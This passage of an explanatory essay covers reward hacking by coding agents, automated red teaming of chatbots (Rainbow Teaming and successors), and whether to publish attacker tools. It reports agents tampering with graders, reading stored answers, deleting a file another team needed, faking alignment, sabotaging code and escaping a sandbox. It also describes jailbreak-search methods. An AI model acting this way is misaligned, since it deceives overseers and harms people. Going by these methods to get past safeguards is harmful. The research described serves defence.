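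*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for measuring this kind of cheating, gives a coding agent a folder with three files: one for its solution, one with test cases and their correct answers, and a script that runs the solution on those cases. The agent can read and edit all three. The benchmark also holds back a random 30% of the test cases (at most ten) without telling the agent. For example, if the task were to find the largest number in a list and there were ten test cases, three would be hidden.

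| Submission | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A program that finds the largest number | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| A program that looks up the stored answer in the test file | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| An empty program, with the script edited to report success | 7 of 7 reported | 0 of 3 |

If the reward depends only on the visible tests, all three submissions earn the same reward. An agent that can solve the problem may well do so. On a problem it can't solve, only the cheats earn any reward, so training reinforces them.

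Hidden tests catch both cheats in the table, but they miss errors in cases that no test covers. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded solutions from a set that researchers had used to train a coding model. Of these, 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a case that the task description mentioned. The audit also tried once to exploit each task it tested from newer collections. It found 23 exploitable tasks among 100 sampled from one collection, 9 among 112 in another and 2 among 62 in a third. Careful construction evidently helps, and a single attempt probably misses some exploits.

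Adding a judge model doesn't close every loophole. *Gaia2* (2026) describes training runs in which an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and made it approve wrong answers. The researchers then fixed this by adding a check on style.

### Searching for exploits before training

A developer who finds the loopholes first can close them before any model trains on them. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates this with two agents. The hacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task. When it succeeds, the fixer studies the exploit and patches the verifier, which forces the hacker to look for another. The visit counter on the Electronic Arts map has a similar effect, because agents stop earning reward for familiar places.

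Both agents in the loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly small Google model. The researchers then had the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the patched verifiers, sometimes with a known exploit to carry out and sometimes with no hints. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) pursues the same idea, using weaker models with more computing time to prepare environments for stronger agents. On three collections of tasks, the patches lowered the success rate of stronger models attacking without hints.

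A developer can attack a training environment only with models that already exist, and the agent trained there may become better at exploiting it than any of them. Lower attack success rates are encouraging, but they don't show what a model would learn from thousands of attempts in the same environment, with a reward for each success.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a large model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a "hack agent" that probed the training environments for leaks. It found many exploits that the developers had not seen during training and that their existing clean-up did not cover. The developers tightened the clean-up and the access restrictions, ran the hack agent again, and repeated this until it could not exploit any of the environments. As with an empty cell in a quality-diversity archive, this could mean that no exploits remained or that the search failed to find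 them.

Exploits in training environments may be easier to fix than KataGo's weaknesses were. KataGo's defenders could not change the rules of Go, but the owner of a training environment can move the answers out of the agent's reach, which removes every exploit that depends on reading them.

### How often current agents cheat

Agents take such shortcuts in ordinary use as well. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large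 file that another team was still using. The table combines rates from the tracker with rates from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
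| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The top models show that a low rate is achievable. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer's name is a poor guide to a model's rate. We can't tell from these rates whether a model learned to cheat from loopholes in its training, though it is natural to suspect so, and they apply only to Gray Swan's scenarios. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a test by the evaluation organisation METR in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, often through elaborate schemes to steal the grading criteria.

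All five leading models that Britain's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the language model that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

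### From cheating to wider misalignment

The worry about loopholes is that agents learn something broader than the particular trick that earned the reward. If they learned only the trick, a loophole would be little more than a nuisance for developers. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that reinforcing a cheat also made the models it tested cheat elsewhere, where the actions were different and the stakes higher.

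In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which its researchers taught a model about ways of cheating, through prompts or specially written documents, and then trained it on coding environments from the company's own training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things that no one had rewarded, such as faking agreement with its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code, including the study's own code. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

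Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misalignment, and more varied safety training helped. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, helped too. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared. A likely explanation is that a model learns to behave like an untrustworthy agent in general when it cheats against its instructions, but learns only how to pass the tests when it has permission.

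The researchers had given the model knowledge of the cheats and chosen environments that allowed them, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training. InternetUA mentions a second Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training also misbehaved in more serious ways. The audit of coding environments cites this kind of generalisation as a reason to check training data before using computing time on it.

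### Can the developer throw the tester away?

An agent rewarded for finding exploits also gets practice in using them. The developer can address this by running the agent in a sealed environment, keeping the bug fixes and deleting the agent. This clearly works for game testing, because the Electronic Arts agents produced their bug reports during training. The studio does not need the trained network, which has learned to climb around one map.

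The reply also works well for hacker-fixer loops. The hacker is an existing model that the researchers prompted to look for exploits. They did not change the model, so no new exploit hunter remains after they delete the conversation.

Inoculation prompting offers some comfort about agents trained to hunt for exploits, because the developer has told them to do so. If Anthropic's result carries over, this training should cause less general misbehaviour than the same cheats would in an agent told to solve the problem honestly. But the agent would still be just as skilled at finding exploits. That skill is valuable to anyone who tests or attacks other software, so the agent's owner has a reason to keep it.

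The sandbox may also fail to contain the agents. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Developers who set agents to look for loopholes should assume that the agents will also probe the sandbox.

What an agent writes can also remain after the agent is deleted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Some agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that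 had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Reading about an exploit was enough to make cheating more likely on the new problem, with no training between the two problems.

A log of discovered exploits is therefore hazardous to other agents, and the developer should keep it away from them. But what a model learns from such a log depends on how the developer presents it. The MiMo developers wrote training examples based on the cheating they had seen, added them at a middle stage of training, and found that the model's alignment improved.

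If a prompted model does the searching, the logs stay private and the sandbox contains it, there is a good case for discarding the tester and keeping only the repaired environment. That environment is useful for capability as well as safety. A verifier that accepts wrong answers wastes training, so closing its loopholes helps a developer build a stronger model. Xiaomi's hack agent was part of such an effort, and a company with no interest in safety would also have had reason to build one.

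## Rainbow Teaming and diverse automated testing of language models

The testers at Electronic Arts could measure novelty in metres because every place in a game has a position on a map, but the requests people type into a chatbot have no such map. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous or abusive requests, and red teamers write prompts to try to get round the refusals. People still do much of this by hand, trying only the ideas they happen to think of. Since about 2022, researchers have also used language models to write the prompts, which is far cheaper but tends to repeat the same few ideas.

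### Why an attacker trained for success repeats one trick

An attacker model writes a prompt y, the target model answers, and a classifier scores the answer for harmfulness. The attacker's reward R(y) is the average score over the answers the target might give. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker to raise the average reward of its prompts, which doesn't depend on how many different prompts it writes. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (*Stable-GFlowNet*, 2026) note that such attackers end up writing a single high-scoring prompt most of the time, the same mode collapse that appeared in the truck tests.

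A small invented example shows why. Suppose only three prompts work, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8.

| How often the attacker writes each prompt | Prompt A (0.9) | Prompt B (0.8) | Prompt C (0.8) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.83 |
| Trained for success only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| In proportion to reward | 36% | 32% | 32% | 0.84 |

Training for success raises average reward by about seven points but loses two working attacks. A developer who then trains the chatbot to refuse prompt A still doesn't know about B and C.

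### The grid, the mutator and the judge

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) treated the problem as quality-diversity search. The team, from Meta, University College London and Oxford, adapted MAP-Elites and took direct inspiration from MADRID, an earlier search for football blunders that Samvelyan also led.

Rainbow Teaming's archive has ten risk categories along one side, such as fraud, self-harm and cybercrime, and ten attack styles along the other, such as role play, slang and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. A language model called the mutator writes the first prompts from scratch. The mutator then repeatedly rewrites prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge model compares the answers. The mutator and the judge were both versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

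1. It picks a prompt at random from the archive, and separately picks a cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompt works badly.
2. The mutator rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the new cell's risk category and once to fit its style.
3. A filter compares the result with the original by counting shared runs of words. If the two are too alike, the search discards the new prompt. This removed about 24% of them.
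4. The target answers the new prompt.
5. The judge reads this answer next to the answer that the cell's current prompt produced, and picks the more harmful one. It does this several times with the order swapped, because judge models tend to favour one position, and the majority decides.
6. If the new answer wins, the new prompt takes the cell.

MAP-Elites measures a new solution and then finds the cell it belongs to. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and instructs the mutator to write a prompt that fits it, so it needs no classifier to sort prompts, and the mutator can't skip whole categories. However, a cell's label records the instruction given to the mutator, and the resulting prompt may not match that instruction.

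### What 92% measured

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew an unsafe answer from the smallest Llama 2 chat model and from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The figure was 98% for two other small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Larger versions of Llama 2 were no more resistant, with attack success rates of 90% or more at every size. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't measure how vulnerable current systems are.

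An attack success rate also depends on which evaluator judges the answers. Samvelyan and colleagues used two that played no part in choosing the winning prompts: GPT-4 and Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard counted an attack as successful only if the answer fell into the cell's risk category. Neither evaluator checked the attack style.

To test these evaluators, four of the researchers labelled 100 answers by hand. They agreed with one another 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. Much higher agreement would be hard to achieve, but the success rate on those answers still varied, from 66% according to GPT-4 to 70% according to the people and 77% according to Llama Guard. In a separate search for prompts that elicit help with cyberattacks, an automatic classifier counted every prompt as successful against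 all four targets, while a human expert counted between 80% and 94%.

The rate depends even more on what the attacker has to achieve. The main test counted any unsafe answer in roughly the right category, so 92% is not the chance that a particular harmful request succeeds. The team also tried 100 specific harmful behaviours from a public benchmark called JailbreakBench, with ten prompts for each and four chances per prompt. The benchmark's classifier judged 8 of the 1,000 prompts successful, and Llama Guard judged 66 successful. Rainbow Teaming still beat PAIR, an established automatic method that attacks one behaviour at a time. With the same mutator, PAIR had 1 success by the benchmark's classifier and 14 by Llama Guard.

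A system prompt telling Llama 2 to put safety first cut the attack success rate to 51% as scored by GPT-4 and 74% as scored by Llama Guard. Meta had already withdrawn that prompt because it also made the model refuse harmless questions.

### Transfer between models

The team also tested each archive on models it had not attacked. The table shows the percentage of prompts that worked within four attempts, as judged by Llama Guard.

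| Archive built against | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95 | 57 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.7 | 10 | 96 | 65 | 12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 16 | 93 | 93 | 41 |

On average, a prompt was about half as successful on a new model as on the one it was developed against. Prompts that beat the better-defended Llama models mostly worked on weaker models, while prompts that beat Mistral almost never worked on Llama 2. A tester who wants attacks that reveal weaknesses in many models should therefore search against a well-defended one. The GPT-4o results also show that a closed model, which outsiders can't inspect, shared weaknesses with open ones.

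### What the search loses without its parts

Samvelyan and colleagues compared the search with two reduced versions. One ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cell. Both did worse, which supports the stepping-stone idea from the first section, that a successful attack in one category is often a good starting point for another.

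Removing the similarity filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99% but made the test worse, because the search copied a few strong prompts into many cells and changed only the topic. A measure of how much the archive's prompts overlap in wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 means identical.

The researchers also replaced the judge's comparisons with a score, the probability that Llama Guard assigned to an answer being unsafe. The score-based search did better than the original when evaluated by Llama Guard but worse when evaluated by GPT-4, and the researchers thought its prompts were poorer. This is reward hacking, because the search was optimizing for what Llama Guard would flag, which is not quite the same as what is harmful. The problem was only apparent because the researchers used a second evaluator. The score also has a maximum of 1, and once a cell's prompt reached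 it, no later prompt could beat it, so the archive almost stopped changing. Comparisons don't have this limit, since a new answer can always be judged more harmful than the current one.

Comparisons are slow, however, and they become slower if each cell holds many prompts. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) therefore returns to scoring prompts. Its search writes 20 new prompts at a time, drops the near-duplicates, and adds every prompt whose probability of drawing an unsafe answer exceeds 0.6. It never overwrites existing prompts, so a cell can accumulate many of them.

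In 1,000 rounds against Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 different prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. This comparison favors RainbowPlus because Rainbow Teaming's archive can hold only 100 prompts. When Dang and colleagues kept only RainbowPlus's best prompt per cell, 95.55% of those prompts worked in tests with one set of starting questions, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. Rainbow Teaming did much worse in these tests than in Meta's, and on another model, Gemma 2 9B, its success rate was under 3% with one set of starting questions. Part of the reason may be that the mutator had only 3 billion parameters.

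RainbowPlus's scores may still reflect the evaluator's mistakes. The method uses a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 to guide its search, and Dang and colleagues grade the results with the 8-billion-parameter version. Because the two models are closely related, the grader could share the mistakes that the search learns to exploit. An unrelated evaluator, like the GPT-4 check in the original study, would be a harder test.

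### Training on the failures, and searching again

To get training material, Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search 15 times against the smallest Llama 2, which gave them 1,500 prompts. They set aside the 300 from three of the runs. A larger Llama 2 wrote refusals to the other 1,200, and the team fine-tuned the small model, training it a little further on these examples.

| Test of the small Llama 2 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
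|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts that succeed, by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Held-out prompts that succeed, by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success rate of PAIR on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |
| Success rate of a fresh Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| Score on school maths problems | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 41.2% | 40.5% |

After the drop to 0.3%, about one of the 300 prompts still worked. The model had not seen these prompts, but they came from the same search, against the same unrepaired model, with the same categories and mutator. The result shows that the model learned to resist that kind of prompt and didn't just memorise 1,200 examples. The fall in PAIR's success rate suggests that this resistance extends to a different attack method.

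The fresh search is a different kind of test because it adapts to the repaired model, discarding prompts that no longer work and building on those that do, as a determined attacker would. After another 2,000 rounds, 39% of its prompts succeeded. The fine-tuning was useful, since it more than halved the success rate of an adaptive search. But a developer who reported only the 0.3% would have understated the remaining weakness more than a hundredfold. Similarly, KataGo soon beat each adversary it had trained against, then lost to the next one.

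The 39% could also rise with a longer search or a better mutator. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of searching and fine-tuning to make the model more robust, but they did not run any. They also did not measure how often the fine-tuned model refuses harmless questions. Its helpfulness score fell only from 0.518 to 0.513, but a model fine-tuned only on refusals could easily refuse too much.

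### Rewarding novelty, or sampling in proportion to reward

Rainbow Teaming prompts an existing model to write attacks and stores them in an archive, without training the attacker. Other researchers train the attacker and reward it for variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) mentions two such methods from 2024. Curiosity-driven red teaming, by Hong and colleagues, adds a novelty objective to the reward for success, much like the curiosity bonus for game-playing agents. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI used multi-step reinforcement learning that rewards an attack for differing from the attacker's earlier attempts. Both methods encourage variety through the reward, whereas Rainbow Teaming does so through its grid of categories. Researchers using the reward methods don't have to list categories in advance, but they still have to define what counts as different.

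A third approach gives up on maximising reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, as in the last row of the invented example. The ideal attacker satisfies

π(y) = R(y) / Z

where π(y) is the probability of writing prompt y, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible prompt, so earlier versions estimated Z during training. Kwon and colleagues found that bad estimates made the training unstable and could bring the mode collapse back. Their method compares two prompts instead, with the loss

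L = [log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]²

Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. If one prompt has a reward of 0.8 and another 0.4, the loss is zero when the attacker writes the first twice as often as the second. The paper proves that an attacker with zero loss on all pairs writes prompts in exactly the proportions that the older method aimed for.

The rewards are noisy too, because the target may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the method ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal. Classifiers also often give meaningless text a harmfulness score of 0.2 or 0.3, and an attacker can get stuck producing it, much as a curious agent can get stuck watching a noisy television. To prevent this, Kwon and colleagues set the reward to zero for any prompt whose least likely words are too improbable under an ordinary language model.

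In their main comparison, the new method produced 134 distinct attacks and the earlier GFlowNet 17, with a success rate of 92%. They argue that archive methods find fewer highly harmful answers because these methods depend on how well an untrained model follows instructions. That is plausible for a small mutator like the one in RainbowPlus. Unlike an archive, though, a sampler favours prompts with high rewards wherever they are, so nothing directs it to a risk category where attacks rarely succeed, and that may be the category a tester most needs to check.

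### How trained attackers lose their variety

Tava, who works at Microsoft, measured how fast the narrowing happens when an attacker and a defender train against each other. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each of the 12 rounds updated the attacker twice and the defender once. Before each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful behaviours and received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

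To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 other behaviours and converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each behaviour b, d_b is the average distance between its prompts. The share of variety that the attacker keeps is then

retention = (sum of d_b for the trained attacker) / (sum of d_b for the untrained attacker)

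Retention of variety ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Variety first increased in two of them, with retention as high as 1.66, so an early check would have missed the later loss. From start to end, the share of behaviours on which the attacker's first try succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Successful attacks also shifted towards requests framed as fiction or as hypothetical questions, which made up none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes and 63% of the successes in the last three updates.

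Some of the loss reflects longer prompts, because long texts tend to have similar embeddings. Comparing prompts of similar length reduces the loss to 28–32%. Tava also looked at the results before deciding when to stop, which makes the margins of error look smaller than they are.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause by running the same set-up in three versions: with both models learning, with a fixed defender, and with an attacker that learned half as fast.

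| | Both models learn | Fixed defender | Slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 attacker updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Test attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Training attacks with the commonest opening words, updates 21 to 24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

The attacker narrowed its range of attacks even against a defender that never changed, so the defender closing off old attacks can't be the main reason. A learning defender seems to have delayed the narrowing, but each version ran only once, and the first two versions had already diverged before the defender's first update could have had any effect.

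The reward is the more likely cause. In all 72 updates of the earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. New attacks that resembled an earlier success also succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often than others. Rewarding only success therefore leads the attacker to repeat the kinds of attacks that worked before, and each update starts from a slightly narrower set. Tava did not test a reward that includes novelty, which is the obvious remedy, so the experiments support this explanation but do not prove it. They also give no evidence on whether the curiosity and OpenAI methods prevent the problem.

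In the follow-up, most attacks began with the same four words by the end, and their embeddings had moved much closer together. Yet a measure of variety based on three-word phrases stayed within 4% of its starting value in every version. If Tava had used only that measure, the attacker would have appeared to keep its variety.

### Species, and why diversity has no single measure

Rainbow Teaming's grid finds only the kinds of attack that somebody wrote on its axes. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, tried to let the categories emerge during the search. In nature, species evolve separately, and a successful one doesn't replace all the others. The method, ToxSearch-S, imitates this by sorting prompts into groups as it finds them. The distance between two prompts is

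d = 0.7 · d_text + 0.3 · d_response

where d_text compares the prompts' embeddings and d_response compares the kinds of toxicity in the target's answers, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A prompt joins the species with the nearest leader, its best member, if d is below 0.25. Otherwise it waits in a reserve that may later form a new species. With a text distance of 0.2 and a response distance of 0.2, d is 0.2 and the prompt joins. If the response distance is 0.5, d is 0.29 and it doesn't, although the wording is just as close. Each species keeps at most 25 prompts and stops producing offspring after seven generations without progress.

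In five runs against Llama 3.1 8B, the highest toxicity score was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. Shelar and Desell (2026) did not find the same advantage in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, which repeated the comparison with RainbowPlus added, using seven runs per method and about 1,000 scored prompts per run. ToxSearch-S now had the lowest median peak score and RainbowPlus the highest, but the differences were too small to be reliable with so few runs.

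The two methods did differ in variety, but which was more varied depended on the measure. Among the 50 most successful prompts of each run, RainbowPlus had the larger average distance between prompts, while ToxSearch-S had more separate clusters. As an invented example, suppose one search finds two groups of five identical prompts, 0.8 apart. Of the 45 possible pairs, 25 cross between the groups, so the average distance is 25 × 0.8 / 45 = 0.44. Another search finds five groups of two identical prompts, all 0.4 apart. Now 40 pairs cross between groups, and the average is 40 × 0.4 / 45 = 0.36. The first search has the larger average distance even though it found three fewer kinds of attack.

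*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compares two ways of measuring similarity and two ways of grouping prompts into species. Similarity was measured either with embeddings or with a model that predicts whether one text implies the other. Species formed either around a leader, as before, or by chaining, where a prompt joins if it is close to enough members. Each version had ten runs of 2,000 prompts, all starting from the same 50.

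| Similarity measure | Grouping | Species at the end (median) | Score of the 50 best prompts (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chaining | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chaining | 2 | 0.80 |
| None (no species) | None | none | 0.60 |

The version with only two species tied for the best score. Chaining with implication had linked unrelated prompts through a series of intermediates. In a preliminary test on 3,139 prompts, 81% of those it placed in species were off their species' topic, compared with 2% for chaining with embeddings. The 21 top-scoring species from chaining with embeddings covered 20 topics, while 70 top-scoring prompts from chaining with implication covered only seven, and 34 of those prompts descended from a single starting prompt.

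The differences in score are uncertain, since the margins of error include zero. In every version, the best prompts became more alike as the search went on, and dividing the population into species did not reliably slow this down. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting scores, group structure, variety of meaning and coverage of topics side by side. Reporting all four would help readers judge claims that a red-teaming method is "diverse". Developers of driving tests face the same difficulty when they choose how to measure coverage.

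### Whether developers use these methods

Meta offers the clearest evidence of a developer using quality-diversity search. Nine of the twelve people who developed Rainbow Teaming worked there, and the team tested it on Meta's own Llama models. The LORIA web page on quality diversity lists Rainbow Teaming among the prominent uses of MAP-Elites. However, the Rainbow Teaming paper describes research on finished models and suggests building the method into the fine-tuning stages as future work.

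Microsoft's published practice, as Tava summarises it, includes a "break-fix" cycle that ties red teaming to safety training, a tool called PyRIT for recurring tests, and lessons about the importance of human judgment from red teaming more than 100 products. This shows that a large developer trains on what its red teams find, but not that a search for variety found the failures. Tava's own experiments used small open models, not deployed systems. OpenAI has published its multi-step method, but that alone doesn't establish that the company uses it to test new models before release.

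The research is therefore close to the people who build the models, but it is unclear whether any release decision depends on the results of a diverse automated search. Outside readers can at least ask for the success rate of a new search against the repaired model, which the Rainbow Teaming experiment showed to matter.

### The same search with trivia questions

Samvelyan and colleagues also used their search to find gaps in a model's knowledge instead of harmful responses. The grid had axes for topic, question word and length. A question scored well if the small Llama 2 answered it worse than the 70-billion-parameter version did, a measure similar to MADRID's regret score. The questions in the archive averaged 0.91, compared with 0.79 for questions written from scratch.

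Developers can use such questions to find out what a model doesn't know, and training on them could make it more knowledgeable. The researchers say the method could drive "open-ended self-improvement", but they did not train a model on the questions. Changing from harm to trivia required new axes, new mutator instructions and a different judge, while the loop stayed almost the same. Earlier projects had used language models to vary text in evolutionary searches, so the loop was not new. The main additions for safety were the pairwise judge and the similarity filter, and both would help in any search that a language model scores.

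## Publishing attacker models and archives of adversarial prompts

Researchers who run a Rainbow Teaming search end up with code that finds attacks on chatbots and a list of attacks that work. Both are dual-use, so the researchers have to decide how much to publish.

### What each release saves a misuser

A team can publish its search code, a trained attacker model, the archive of prompts that the search found, or a paper about its method.

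| Release | Work it saves a misuser | What a defender gains |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Thinking of the method | The same idea, and a chance to check the claims |
| Search code | Writing and debugging the program | A test to run on their own model, and to repeat after each repair |
| Trained attacker model | Paying for the training | Cheap tests, and a standard opponent for comparing models |
| Archive of working prompts | Running any search at all | Examples to train on |

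Withholding code protects less than it used to. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) used AI agents to turn papers about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, into working programs. The agents rebuilt 30 attacks, taking an average of 28 minutes each. They could consult the original code for 22 of these. For the other eight they had only the paper, and their versions' success rates averaged about 4.5 percentage points below the published ones.

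In a more direct test, the agents rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the papers alone and once with the code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The code added between 5 and 49 percentage points, and it helped most with complicated attacks. The researchers had picked some of these attacks because the agents' versions had beaten the published results by the widest margins, so the average gain probably overstates what code usually adds. Without the code, a misuser would still get less effective attacks, but would no longer need to be a good programmer to build them.

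A trained attacker model saves more work. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that receives its goal as part of the input, such as getting the target to write malware. Training improved its attacks even on goals it had not been trained on. The attacker began as an ordinary model with safety training, which did not stop it from becoming effective. Other researchers save work too. Dang and colleagues, for example, used a rival team's already trained attacker when they compared RainbowPlus with that team's method.

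Using an archive of working prompts takes no skill, because the user only has to paste them in. The archive goes out of date faster than other releases, since a developer can train a chatbot to refuse its prompts. But a developer cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so an archive built against such a model keeps working on them. Developers need the archive less than the other releases, because testing a repaired model properly takes a new search, which requires the search code.

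### Heavy compute and undirected search

Samvelyan and colleagues argue that criminals are unlikely to use Rainbow Teaming because it needs a lot of computing power and its undirected search is less likely to produce a prompt for a specific purpose, such as writing a fake news article about a particular public figure.

The first reason weakened quickly. Each round of Samvelyan and colleagues' search took seven calls to a language model, so a run of 2,000 rounds took 14,000 calls, each on a batch of prompts. The team had 128 to 256 high-end A100 GPUs, and a run took about two days. Much of that compute went to running large models as mutator and judge. Dang and colleagues used far smaller models and needed only a single, less powerful GPU. Their search for prompts matching 400 specific harmful requests took 1.45 hours on average, which an individual can easily afford. Samvelyan and colleagues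 had predicted that better models would reduce the compute needed for judging.

The second reason depends on how the user sets up the grid. When Samvelyan and colleagues aimed their search at the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench, it found at least one working prompt for 41 of them according to Llama Guard, but for only 7 according to the benchmark's classifier. RainbowPlus did much better on its 400 requests, with an average success rate of 81.1% across 12 models. The rate was between 79% and 98% on ten small open models, but 29% on GPT-4o Mini and 6% on GPT-4.1 Nano, so even in 2025 the method worked much less often on better-defended models. Dang and colleagues, who developed RainbowPlus, also counted any unsafe answer to a prompt derived from the request as a success, and such an answer is easier to get than the help the request asked for.

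I think a better argument for publishing is that someone with a single harmful request gains little from variety and can already use a simpler public method like PAIR. Variety is more useful to someone who wants a stock of jailbreaks that will still be useful after the next fix.

Prompts that transfer between models also help a misuser, who can search against an open model in private and then try the results on a commercial chatbot. Even the archive that did worst on GPT-4o, the one built against Mistral, would supply about a dozen working prompts out of 100. Transfer is unreliable, though. Fang and colleagues found one attack that always worked on one model and never on another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another trained separately on the same data recipe, although the models in that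 study were tiny. A misuser can't count on any particular prompt, but can easily try a hundred if the provider doesn't notice.

Samvelyan and colleagues also withheld the instructions they gave to the mutator, to prevent misuse. Dang and colleagues wrote their own instructions and published their whole program the following year, with guidelines encouraging ethical use.

### A warning from drug discovery

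The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how people could misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's software proposed new molecules and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. To prepare for the talk, the researchers changed the software to reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated highly toxic, including a known nerve agent, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Nobody made any of them. The researchers said that in decades of using computers to improve health, they had never thought about the possibility of misuse.

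Switching the program from avoiding toxicity to seeking it was easy because it could already detect toxicity. Rainbow Teaming doesn't need such a change. Its judge already rewards harmful answers, so a developer and an abuser can run the same program with the same scoring.

Someone would still have to make a toxic molecule before it could cause harm, although the researchers warned that companies that synthesise chemicals to order face few checks. A jailbreak works as soon as someone types it, but its harm is limited by what the chatbot knows and can do.

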